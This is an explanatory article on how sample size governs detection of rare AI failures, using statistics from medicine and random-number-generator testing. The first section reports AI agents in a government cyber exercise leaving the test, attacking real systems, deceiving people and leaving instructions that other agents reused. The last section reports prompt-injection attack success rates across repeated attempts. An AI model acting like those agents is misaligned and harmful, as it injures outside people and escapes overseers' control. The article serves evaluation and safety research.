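# Detecting AI failures that appear only at larger evaluation sample sizes

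## Why do some failures appear only when the sample grows?

Some AI failures do not appear in a hundred queries or a ten-minute run but do appear in a million queries or a run of several days, even though the system may be exactly the same. Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem with rare side effects, and much of the arithmetic comes from them. The *sample size* is the number of independent trials in a test. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that one trial shows the unwanted behaviour. A *clean test* is one in which the tester observes no failures.

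In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs by seven models. Most runs went as intended, but in 10 an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the open internet, in the worst case by deceiving them. AISI found no resulting harm but treated this as a serious incident.

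Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. If every run carried that risk, each had a 91.8% chance of passing without incident, and a tester who stopped after 10 runs would have had a 43% chance (0.918¹⁰) of seeing no incidents.

The pooled rate is too low for some models and too high for others. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 9 of the 10 failing runs came from AISI's 43 runs of Anthropic's own Mythos 5. The tenth came from 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none in 44 runs combined. At Mythos 5's rate of 21%, a sample of ten runs would show no failures only about 10% of the time, compared with 75% at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 1 in 35.

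### Rare events, small shifts and late starts

A small test can pass a faulty system for three different reasons, and more testing of the wrong kind cures none of them.

The failure may be rare. If a system does something plainly wrong about once in a thousand trials, a test of a hundred trials will usually miss it. One occurrence is enough to show that the failure exists, so the remedy is to run more trials.

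A failure may instead be a small shift in a rate. For example, a model choosing between two equally good job applicants might pick the first-listed applicant 51% of the time. Because the fault is only in the proportion, a reader could go through every transcript and find no wrong answer. To detect the shift, a tester needs many more trials and a baseline to compare them with.

A failure may begin only late in a run. If an agent works properly for two hours and fails in the third, even a million ten-minute runs will miss the failure because none lasts long enough. Detecting it requires longer runs.

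Real cases mix these causes. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 turned to a real software project after its first attempts at the task had failed. A tester who stopped that run early would not have seen this behaviour, and one who did only a few full-length runs might also have missed it.

### What counts as one trial

"Ten thousand trials" can mean at least three things, and the failure rate means something different in each case. A tester can give the model 10,000 different queries once each, and the rate is then how often the model fails across the range of things people ask. A tester can also repeat one query 10,000 times, since a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. The rate is then how often the model fails on that one query.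 Or the trials can be 10,000 whole runs, in each of which an agent takes hundreds of steps, and the rate is how often the agent fails at some point during a run.

The Mythos 5 case includes both of these rates. Of 43 whole runs, 9 (21%) contained an unsanctioned action. Anthropic also resumed one transcript many times from the same point. In 83% of these replays, Kumari writes, Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project, against 0 to 13% for three other models in similar conditions. Most whole runs may never reach the situation where the replays start, so the 83% measures how the model behaves once it is there. The 21% also includes unsanctioned actions other than that attack, so the two rates don't count the same behaviour. Quoting 83% as the chance that a run goes wrong would overstate it about fourfold, but the whole-run rate alone gives little idea of how reliably that one situation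 brings out the behaviour.

### The detection probability

For a rare event, the chance that a test finds anything follows in three steps. One trial shows no failure with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent and share the same p, the probabilities multiply, so all n trials are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The *detection probability*, the chance of at least one failure in n trials, is what remains:

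1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs on average once in 1,000 trials, a test of 100 trials has a 9.5% chance of revealing it at least once. That chance rises to 63% with 1,000 trials and reaches 95% with about 3,000.

People tend to expect a thousand trials to reveal a failure that occurs once per thousand. A thousand trials do contain one such failure on average, but some sets contain two or three and 37% contain none. If each trial fails with a small probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e raised to the power −np. The chance of detection therefore depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures. It is 63% when np is one and 95% when np is three, whether p is one in a thousand or one in a million. A tester who wants a 95% chance of detecting a one-in-a-million failure needs about three million trials.

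Some failures are so rare that a small sample will probably miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have had internet access. The search found three incidents, comprising six runs, in which a model broke into real systems. That is about one run in 23,500. If such runs had been spread evenly across the transcripts, a sample of 1,000 would have had a 96% chance of containing none of them. But four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise that hit the same target, and all three incidents arose in exercises from one outside supplier, who had left the internet connection open by mistake. A thousand transcripts from other suppliers would therefore have contained none of them, while a much smaller sample of the right exercises could have been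 enough to find one.

### Why small shifts need so many trials

With a shifted rate the tester sees "failures" from the first few trials onward and has to decide whether there are too many of them. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test flags a difference of a stated size when the difference is real. By the usual convention, the tester accepts a false alarm 5% of the time and asks for 80% power. (For a rare event under the rule "one failure and the system fails", the detection probability is the power.)

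Suppose one version of a model does something 50% of the time and the next version does it 51% of the time. A tester runs n trials on each and compares the two proportions. The measured difference varies by chance, typically by about √(0.5/n) (the standard error). At 100 trials per version, the standard error is 7 percentage points, and the chance of detecting the true one-point difference (the power) is about 5%, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. At 10,000 trials per version, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, but the power is still only about 29%.

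To reach 80%, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 keep false alarms down to 5%, and another 0.84 put four-fifths of the possible results on the far side of the line. Solving for n gives the standard approximation:

n per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 50% against 51%, this comes to about 39,000 trials per group. The difference is squared in the denominator because noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the noise takes four times as many trials. Comparing 50% with 60% therefore needs about 385 trials per group, 50% with 55% about 1,600, and 50% with 50.1% close to four million.

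Two conditions reduce the number of trials needed. If the tester knows exactly what the rate should be, as with a coin that should be fair, there is no second group to measure, and about 19,600 trials in total are enough to tell 51% from 50%. If both versions answer the same queries and tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, much of the noise cancels in the comparison.

When a failure is rare and its rate also changes between versions, detecting the change can take far more trials than finding the failure. About 3,000 trials give a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure at least once. Detecting with 80% power that an update has doubled the rate to two in a thousand takes roughly 23,500 trials on each version.

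### Why more short runs may not help

For failures within a run, the useful quantity is the *hazard rate*, the probability of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is the same at every step, a run of T steps is equivalent to T one-step trials, and the chance of seeing a failure depends only on the total number of steps. For example, with a hazard rate of one in 10,000, a thousand runs of 10 steps and 10 runs of 1,000 steps both have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, because both total 10,000 steps.

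Now suppose the hazard is zero for the first 500 steps and one in 5,000 per step after that. The 10 long runs still have a 63% chance of producing the failure, because each includes 500 steps at the higher hazard. The thousand short runs add up to the same number of steps but never produce it, because each ends before the hazard rises. Ten times as many short runs would not change that.

Whether hazards rise over the course of a run is an empirical question. Anthropic reports that the runs in its incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, but these durations don't show when in each run the failure occurred. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* relays an admission that an earlier model's most concerning behaviours emerged only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review had ended.

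### What a clean test rules out

Testers rarely know p in advance. What they have is a result, often zero failures in n trials, and they want to know how large p could still be. The same formula answers this when one turns it round. Ask which failure rate would produce a clean test only 5% of the time, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, and solve:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate for a test with zero failures. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is very nearly 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) presented the rule to doctors in the Journal of the American Medical Association. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*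 (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) later recommended it to surgeons for samples larger than 30 and for when someone reports a complication rate of zero.

| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three | Failures per million uses at the exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 259,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 9,900 |
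| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 2,990 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 998 |

Zero failures in 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate near 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. It is equally compatible with no failures at all. The test rules out substantially higher rates but does not predict how many failures will occur.

The five models with no incident in AISI's exercise illustrate the formula. Their 44 clean runs together put the upper limit on their incident rate at 6.6%, so chance is unlikely to explain why the group did better than Mythos 5. But each model had only about nine runs on average, and nine clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to 28%, which is higher than Mythos 5's 21%. A model with the same rate as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without an incident about one time in eight.

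Two reports on the same test with zero failures may give different upper limits on the failure rate and both be correct. An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With zero failures, the lower limit is zero and the true rate can't be below it, so the interval has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. Its upper limit is about 3.7/n. For 300 trials without a failure, that is 1.2%, while the rule of three gives 1%.

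Adding the upper limits for separate kinds of failure also overstates the limit on their total rate. Suppose a *test battery*, a fixed set of tests applied together to one system, has 20 tests for 20 kinds of failure, each with 300 clean trials. Each kind has an upper limit of 1%, and these limits add up to 20%. But if the true rates summed to 20%, all 20 tests would have had to come out clean by luck. Taken together, the 6,000 clean trials still give an upper limit of about 1% for the sum. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining figures from the rule of three gives a more pessimistic result than the original 5% level implies.

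*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a sharper criticism. It warns that the upper limit, which people use because it seems cautious, can backfire when it goes into a forecast or a decision. A planner who budgets for 10,000 failures in a million uses is budgeting for nearly the worst rate that the test did not rule out. The paper instead recommends a Bayesian approach, which starts with what one believed about the rate beforehand (the prior), updates it on the clean trials, and uses the whole resulting distribution. This approach does not assume that ignorance supplies a neutral starting point. If the planner begins by treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the expected rate after 300 clean trials is 1 in 302. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, the same data give 1 in 602, about half that rate. For a decision about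 cost, the criticism seems right, and the planner should argue openly for a prior. For the narrower job of saying how much a clean test has excluded, the upper limit needs no prior and is hard to improve on.

### The assumptions, and how the AISI runs break them

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, that they share one failure rate, and that the test queries are sampled in the same way as queries in real use. AISI's 122 runs don't meet any of these assumptions.

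One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, because one going wrong made others more likely to go wrong. The 19 actions AISI counted also came from only 10 runs, and most belonged to one line of activity by a single agent, so treating them as 19 separate failures would exaggerate the evidence.

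Bunching can be more misleading when a test finds no failures. After the incident, AISI reviewed some 40,000 old transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If such a search found no failures, the rule of three would limit the failure rate to one in 13,000 when counting transcripts as trials, or one in 1.3 million when counting messages. The second limit is a hundred times lower, but it holds only if messages fail independently of one another. If an agent that goes wrong stays wrong for the rest of its run, the hundred messages in a transcript provide little more evidence than one, and the true share of bad messages could also be close to one in 13,000. Repeating queries raises the same problem. A hundred queries, each repeated a hundred times, make 10,000 trials, but if each query either always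 fails or never does, the effective sample size is 100.

The runs also did not share a single failure rate. The rates for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of seven, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. Pooling unequal rates makes small tests look more likely to catch a failure than they are. Suppose someone picks one of AISI's models at random, in proportion to its number of runs, and tests it ten times. If each model's observed rate is its true rate, the test will show no failures 61% of the time, compared with 43% under the pooled rate. The average number of failures is the same in both calculations, but in the first they are concentrated in tests of Mythos 5. Failure rates also vary between queries to a single model, with similar consequences.

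AISI's tests differed from ordinary use because it had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI reports that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, so neither the 8% nor the 21% can be applied to ordinary customers. A mismatch between tests and real use can also hide failures. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as in its own incidents, and that it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within its scope. Running ten times as many trials of the old checks would have lowered the upper limit on the failure rate tenfold, but only for situations like those in the checks. That limit also holds only if the failure rate stays the same, and the rate may change when the model's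 behaviour changes.

The choice of which trials to count matters as much. After its first search, Anthropic expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents (seven runs, including one that the first search had missed) and nothing else as severe. The rate fell from one in 23,500 in the first search to one in 69 million, although the set of events was almost the same. In most of the added transcripts, the model had little or no opportunity to attack a real system. Such trials enlarge the denominator without testing anything, so adding them to a test that found no failures makes the upper limit on the failure rate much lower than the evidence supports.

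Finally, a failure has to be noticed to be counted. If the tester recognises only half of the failures that occur, p in the formula becomes p/2, and 300 trials with no observed failures are consistent with a true failure rate of about 2%. AISI's agents began acting out of bounds on 25 July, and the institute found out on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up traffic leaving through an anonymity network. It had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself.

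## How do random number test batteries report the size at which a generator fails?

A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a starting value, the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers meant to look like independent random draws. Programmers test generators because a hidden pattern in the numbers can spoil a simulation or make a cryptographic key easier to guess. Every generator eventually repeats itself, so each will fail some test if the tester draws enough numbers. Users want to know how many numbers that takes, and people in this field routinely publish the *first-failure point*, the smallest sample size at which a given test fails.

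### How PractRand works

PractRand, a free test battery, looks for the size at which a generator fails by repeatedly doubling the amount of data it tests. It reads bytes from the generator until it has, typically, 128 MB, runs all its tests on them, and prints a report. It then reads until it has twice as much data, runs the tests again on all of it, and prints another report.

Each result comes with a *p-value*, the probability that truly random data would give a result at least as extreme. (It is unrelated to the failure rate p.) A p-value very close to 1 also counts against the generator, because it means the numbers are too evenly spread. PractRand omits ordinary results from its report and grades the others from "unusual" through several degrees of "suspicious" to "FAIL", with exclamation marks for the worst failures. The grade depends on the test as well as the p-value, so a p-value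 of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ may be "unusual" on one test while 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ is "mildly suspicious" on another.

By default, PractRand stops at the first report with a serious failure. If none occurs, it continues to 32 TB, which would have taken 46 days with the machine and random source in one published example.

### The Mersenne Twister log

Melissa O'Neill, who designed the PCG generators, published a complete log of such a run in PCG's *How to Test with PractRand*. The run tested the 64-bit Mersenne Twister, one of the most widely used generators. PractRand printed 13 reports, from 128 MB to 512 GB. It flagged one result as "unusual" at 128 MB and another at 16 GB (p = 5.6 × 10⁻⁵), but neither anomaly remained at the next doubling. The run produced 2,756 results, enough that a few unusual ones could occur by chance.

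All 265 results were normal at 256 GB. At 512 GB, after just over two and a half hours, two of the 276 results failed. PractRand printed one p-value as approximately zero and the other as about 10⁻³⁵¹. The first-failure point is therefore 512 GB, or more exactly between 256 and 512 GB.

The 32-bit and 64-bit versions of the Mersenne Twister both fail after about 69 billion numbers. The 32-bit version fails at 256 GB, half the size at which the 64-bit version fails, because each of its numbers takes up half as many bytes. A report of a failure size therefore needs to state whether the size is in bytes or in numbers generated.

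PCG also has logs for two deliberately poor generators, called A and B here. The table gives the most serious grade at each size, with its p-value.

| Data so far | Mersenne Twister, 64-bit | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | normal | normal | normal |
| 2 GB | normal | suspicious (1.5 × 10⁻⁶) | normal |
| 4 GB | normal | FAIL (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴) | unusual (2.0 × 10⁻³) |
| 128 GB | normal | stopped | unusual (1.7 × 10⁻⁴) |
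| 256 GB | normal | stopped | mildly suspicious (1.6 × 10⁻⁵) |
| 512 GB | FAIL (about 0) | stopped | FAIL (9.0 × 10⁻¹⁹) |

Generator B has a small bias, and the evidence for it builds up as the data grow. A tester who stopped at 256 GB would have seen a reason to continue, whereas the Mersenne Twister's results showed no warning signs before it failed.

### One flaw, two failure sizes

The Mersenne Twister failed because it stores only 19,937 bits, and each bit of its output is a fixed combination of some of them, added so that two ones make a zero. The PractRand test it failed arranges output bits in a large square table and counts the independent rows, meaning rows that are not sums of other rows. Nearly all rows are independent in a table of truly random bits, but a table filled by the Mersenne Twister has at most 19,937 independent rows, however large it is.

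A small table therefore looks normal, and a table with well over 19,937 rows fails by a wide margin. Judging by the labels in PCG's logs, the largest table PractRand builds at 128 MB has 1,536 rows, and the one that failed at 512 GB had 24,576. That table holds only about 75 MB of bits, so most of the 512 GB was not evidence of the flaw. The run had reached 512 GB when PractRand started building tables of that size, which take a long time to process.

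TestU01, another test library, has a test that targets this weakness. It finds the shortest rule of the Mersenne Twister's kind that would reproduce a given string of bits. A rule's length is the number of earlier bits it spans. Random bits need a rule about half as long as the string, but for the Mersenne Twister the length stops growing at 19,937. A random string of 50,000 bits would need a rule of about 25,000, so 50,000 Mersenne Twister outputs, with one bit taken from each, give a rule that is clearly too short. O'Neill gives 50,000 outputs as enough for TestU01 to detect the flaw. PractRand needed about 1.4 million times as many.

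A generator's first-failure point therefore depends on the test. "The Mersenne Twister fails at 512 GB" is incomplete without "under PractRand's standard tests". O'Neill says the larger figure is arguably the more realistic measure of how serious the flaw is, since PractRand's test is more general. That seems reasonable for ordinary simulations, but not for calculations that depend on the same kind of relation between bits.

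The choice of test can matter more than the amount of data, even within one library. PCG shows a generator called WELL512a passing on all 15 results from TestU01's quickest battery. That battery leaves out the specialised test, which the same generator fails on 5,000 bits in less than a tenth of a second.

### The period law

*TestU01* (L'Ecuyer and Simard, 2007) describes three main test batteries of fixed size. SmallCrush takes 14 seconds, Crush uses about 34 billion numbers and takes an hour, and BigCrush uses about 275 billion and takes five and a half hours. The generator in Java's standard library clearly fails one test in SmallCrush, nine in Crush and 21 in BigCrush. Part of that increase comes from the extra tests in the larger batteries, so the counts don't isolate the effect of sample size.

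To isolate it, L'Ecuyer and Simard built tools for studying a whole family of generators at once. A family shares one design but comes in many sizes. The measure of size is the *period*, ρ, which is how many numbers the generator produces before it repeats. They choose one good member with a period near each power of two, for example from 2¹⁰ to 2³⁰, and enlarge the test on each until it fails decisively. Then they plot the failing size n₀ against the period, both on logarithmic scales. The points often fall close to a straight line, which means that

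n₀ ≈ K × ρ^γ

where K and γ are constants for that family and that test.

Their worked case is the linear congruential generator, an old and simple design that multiplies the current number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after division by a third. For good full-period members of this family they found:

- n₀ ≈ 16 × ρ^(1/2) for the *collision test*, which drops points into a large number of cells and counts how often a point lands in an occupied one
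- n₀ ≈ 16 × ρ^(1/3) for the *birthday spacings test*, which also drops points into cells but then looks at the gaps between the occupied cells and counts how often the same gap recurs

A generator in the Unix standard library has a period of 2⁴⁸. It should fail the birthday spacings test at about 16 times the cube root of its period (16 × 2¹⁶), or roughly a million points, and the collision test at about 16 times the square root (16 × 2²⁴), or 268 million points. By the paper's timings, a generator of this kind can produce enough numbers for a million points in about a hundredth of a second. To raise the failing size tenfold, the period must be 100 times longer for the collision test and 1,000 times longer for birthday spacings.

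The cube root follows from the expected number of repeated gaps, which is about n³/(4k) for n random points in k cells. A linear congruential generator places its points on a regular grid, so the gaps repeat several times as often. The excess becomes obvious once the expected number reaches a handful, which happens when n³ is a small multiple of k. If k is about as large as the period, the number of points needed to expose the generator grows with the cube root of the period.

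The exponent is more certain than the constant. The same paper also reports that 8 times the cube root is enough for practically all generators of this kind. An earlier paper by L'Ecuyer and Simard, *On the performance of birthday spacings tests* (2001), puts the failing size at about the cube root itself in its summary. For a period of 2⁴⁸, the three versions give 65,000, 500,000 and a million. A prediction good to within a factor of 16, made without running the test, is still much more than most testers have, although this one is an extrapolation because the period lies well beyond the range from 2¹⁰ to 2³⁰.

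For some generators, one can calculate the failing sample size without running any tests. Matsumoto and Nishimura compute the distribution of a sum of successive outputs over all possible starting states, measure how far it departs from the ideal distribution, and derive the sample size needed to reject the generator.

### A suspect result and a clear failure

In the appendix to *A Review of TestU01*, McCullough runs the birthday spacings test on a linear congruential generator with a period of about 2³¹. With 1,000 points in 100 million cells, the expected number of repeated gaps is 2.5. The generator produced 6, for a p-value of 0.04, which is only suspect. With 10,000 points in a trillion cells, the expected number is 0.25, and the generator produced 44, for a p-value too small for the program to print.

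McCullough changed the number of cells as well as the number of points, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of sample size. Both settings still fit the period law. The cube root of 2³¹ is about 1,290, so 1,000 points fall just short of the lowest version of the law, and 10,000 points are close to the version with the factor of 8.

L'Ecuyer and Simard count a clear failure only when the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁰ or within 10⁻¹⁰ of 1. This is much stricter than in most sciences, where a p-value of 0.04 would count as significant. A battery reports hundreds of p-values, so a single value of 0.01 is weak evidence of failure. Testers can nearly always draw more numbers, and once the sample is past the size at which the generator fails, the p-value usually approaches 0 or 1 exponentially fast. They therefore lose little by waiting for an extreme value.

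When a p-value falls between a clear pass and a clear failure, the test can be repeated on fresh output. One of the generators L'Ecuyer and Simard recommend had a p-value of 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ on one test. They repeated that test five times on separate stretches of output and got 0.66, 0.86, 0.34, 0.10 and 0.22, so they attributed the first result to chance. McCullough also requires a failure to recur with a different seed. He would not count a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ with one seed and 10⁻⁶ with another as a failure.

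Haramoto, in *Automation of statistical tests on randomness to obtain clearer conclusion*, turns this practice into a fixed procedure. A p-value between 0.1 and 0.9 means the generator passes, and one within 10⁻⁸ of 0 or 1 means it fails. For any other p-value, the program doubles the sample size, draws entirely new numbers and tests again. It stops after a set number of rounds, such as six, if the result is still unclear.

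Haramoto tried this on a simple generator with a known weakness. In theory, the risky sample size was about 116,000 blocks of bits. The adaptive test began at 50,000 blocks.

| Seed | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | fails |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻² | 8.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | fails |
| 3 | 0.20 | | | | passes |

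With seeds 1 and 2 the procedure detected the fault, although the p-values didn't fall steadily as the sample size grew. With seed 3 the faulty generator passed, because the test ended after one ordinary p-value at too small a size. Another weak generator failed at 1, 8 and 4 million blocks with three different seeds, so the failing size can vary eightfold even when the generator and the test stay the same.

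Haramoto then made 96 of the tests in Crush adaptive. The generator from McCullough's example failed 6 of them in their original form and 14 in the adaptive form, while the Mersenne Twister failed 2 in both. The adaptive versions usually took three to five times as long. No generator that passed all the original tests failed an adaptive one. Haramoto takes these results as a sign that the designers of Crush had chosen their sample sizes well.

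### The same amount of data in many short streams

Large simulations often use many streams of random numbers at once, each from the same kind of generator but with its own starting state. Testers can check the streams together by taking numbers from each in turn and feeding the mixture to the battery. *Quality Assurance*, a documentation page for the Python library randomgen, gives results for three variants of the Mersenne Twister at up to 128 GB in total. All three failed at 64 GB when the data came from 4 or 32 streams, but none failed when it came from 8,196.

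According to that page, the streams were too short. Dividing 128 GB among 8,196 streams leaves about 2.1 million numbers from each. TestU01's specialised test needs only 50,000, so it could detect the flaw in every stream. PractRand could not detect it because of how the testers had divided the data.

The streams' short length is probably only part of the reason, though, and the way they are related seems to matter too. With 32 streams, each was an eighth as long as with 4, yet the failure came at the same total size. One of the variants also failed at 64 GB with 8,196 streams when the testers made them by jumping ahead in a single sequence instead of seeding each one separately.

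The 64 GB figure also depends on the settings. These runs used PractRand's expanded test set and a wider range of transformations of the data, both of which are off by default. ManKier's *practrand-RNG_test*, a copy of the program's manual page, describes the normal tests as "optimized for sensitivity per time". With the default settings, the randomgen page lists a single Mersenne Twister stream as passing at 4 TB, whereas O'Neill found a failure at 512 GB. O'Neill's finding is the better evidence because anyone can read her log result by result.

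### What carries over to AI models

AI testers can use the same format as O'Neill's log, which lists the exact generator, the seed, the test set, the last size without a failure and the size that failed. A report of "no failures in 10,000 queries" needs the same details, especially the test. Changing the test changed the size at which the Mersenne Twister failed by a factor of more than a million, and few AI testers could enlarge a sample that much. AI testers can also follow up a doubtful result with a larger, fresh sample, as generator testers do. The result with many short streams has a parallel in agent runs that end before the hazard rises.

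The statistics carry over less well to AI models, because they rest on an exact *null hypothesis*, a statement of how a faultless system would behave. For a generator, the null hypothesis is that the numbers are independent and evenly distributed, and testers can use it to calculate how every test should come out. AI models seldom have an equivalent. The choice between two equally good job applicants comes close, since the right rate is 50%. But no theory gives the right distribution of answers to a medical question, so the tester has to supply a baseline or a judge, and either may be wrong. With a large enough sample, even a small error in the baseline will look like a failure of the model.

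A generator is also a fixed program, so anyone who runs it with O'Neill's seed gets the same numbers and the same failure at the same point. L'Ecuyer and Simard found that a generator that fails a test decisively from one seed will often fail it from most others, so one long stretch of output can represent the rest. An AI model, by contrast, may fail on only a few queries, and its developer may replace it between tests.

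Doubling the sample size is also more expensive for AI evaluations than for random number generators. The Mersenne Twister run went through twelve doublings in an afternoon. Twelve doublings from 100 queries would bring an AI evaluation to 409,600, and if each trial is an agent run lasting several hours, even three or four doublings may be too expensive.

A random number generator is certain to fail at some sample size, and its period gives a rough idea of that size. An AI model may never show a particular fault, however long the test, and it has no equivalent of a period, so any estimate of the size at which it fails has to start from measured failures.

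## How do AI evaluations report failures against the number of attempts?

AI developers rarely publish anything as complete as O'Neill's log, but for one kind of failure, *prompt injection*, some report how the result changes with the number of attempts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent that reads it obeys as if it had come from the user. Attackers can usually try again easily, so testers want to know how often a single attempt succeeds and how often at least one of ten or a hundred does.

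Most of the figures are in *system cards*, the long documents that developers publish with a new model to describe how they tested it. The trials in these tests are repeated attempts at one scenario, such as an agent sorting a user's inbox. A scenario counts as broken once any attempt succeeds.

### Attempt counts in Anthropic's system cards

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the security firm Gray Swan measured how often attacks succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. It selected attacks that had worked on several models from a pool written by expert testers. Anthropic published the results as charts in the model card. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the chart from the launch announcement, which gives success rates of 4.7% within 1 attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63.0% within 100. The Decoder's *Opus 4.5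 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the same figures.

These figures probably include attacks typed in by the user as well as instructions hidden in outside material. The card has one chart for hidden instructions alone and another, with higher success rates, for both kinds of attack. Anthropic's next card gives Opus 4.5 an attack success rate of 16.5% within 100 attempts, counting only hidden instructions and after correcting some grading errors. The almost fourfold difference in the 100-attempt figure therefore seems to come from the choice of attacks and, to some extent, the grading.

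Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results for up to 200 attempts by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that revises its attacks as it goes. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking (longer reasoning before it acts) and no added safeguards, Shade's success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%. In coding tasks, Shade had no successes, even within 200 attempts.

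The 78.6% figure represents only 11 out of 14 scenarios, so its ordinary 95% confidence interval is wide, from 49% to 95%. The total of 14 computer-use scenarios comes from a later card, and it fits these results because every 200-attempt percentage in this test is a multiple of one fourteenth.

Results on the same test also depend heavily on the attacker. In Opus 4.5's own system card, Shade broke none of the computer-use scenarios in 200 attempts at each when the model used extended thinking. When Anthropic retested Opus 4.5 with a stronger version of Shade, 28.0% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of scenarios were broken within 200 attempts. If the first test also had 14 scenarios, as its percentages suggest, it included 2,800 attempts, none of which succeeded. The rule of three would have put the failure rate below about 0.11% per attempt, roughly 1/250 of the rate found with the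 stronger attacker.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) replaces Gray Swan's older benchmark, on which Claude models had reached nearly the best possible score, with a new one of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The card reports failure rates within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% and 20.0% of the time, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, failed 16.5% of the time, and the weakest version of GPT-5.6 failed 43.9%. The Claude models had no extra safeguards, while the others ran on their public services, which may have had some. If anything, this favours the other developers' models.

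### Checking the figures against independence

If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the detection probability formula would give the success rate over several attempts from the rate for one. Opus 4.5's 4.7% would become 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The table shows the measured rates from the launch chart, with the predicted rates in brackets. All five models used their thinking modes.

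| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (38%) | 63.0% (99%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% (53%) | 72.4% (over 99.9%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% (58%) | 85.6% (over 99.9%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% (74%) | 87.8% (over 99.9%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% (74%) | 92.0% (over 99.9%) |

Every measured figure is below the prediction, and the gap is widest at 100 attempts for the two most robust models. For Opus 4.5, the calculated chance that an attempt succeeds given that all earlier ones failed is 4.7% on the first attempt, averages 3.9% over attempts 2 to 10, and averages 0.65% over attempts 11 to 100. The chance fell because the easily broken scenarios broke early, leaving mainly those that hardly ever break, not because the model became more resistant during the test.

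The Opus 5 card supports this explanation. For some tests, it gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios that broke at least once. The last column below shows how many scenarios would have broken if every scenario had the average success rate. All rows are for models with thinking and without safeguards. Each scenario had 200 attempts in the coding and computer-use tests and 10 in the browser test.

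| Model and test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 126 |
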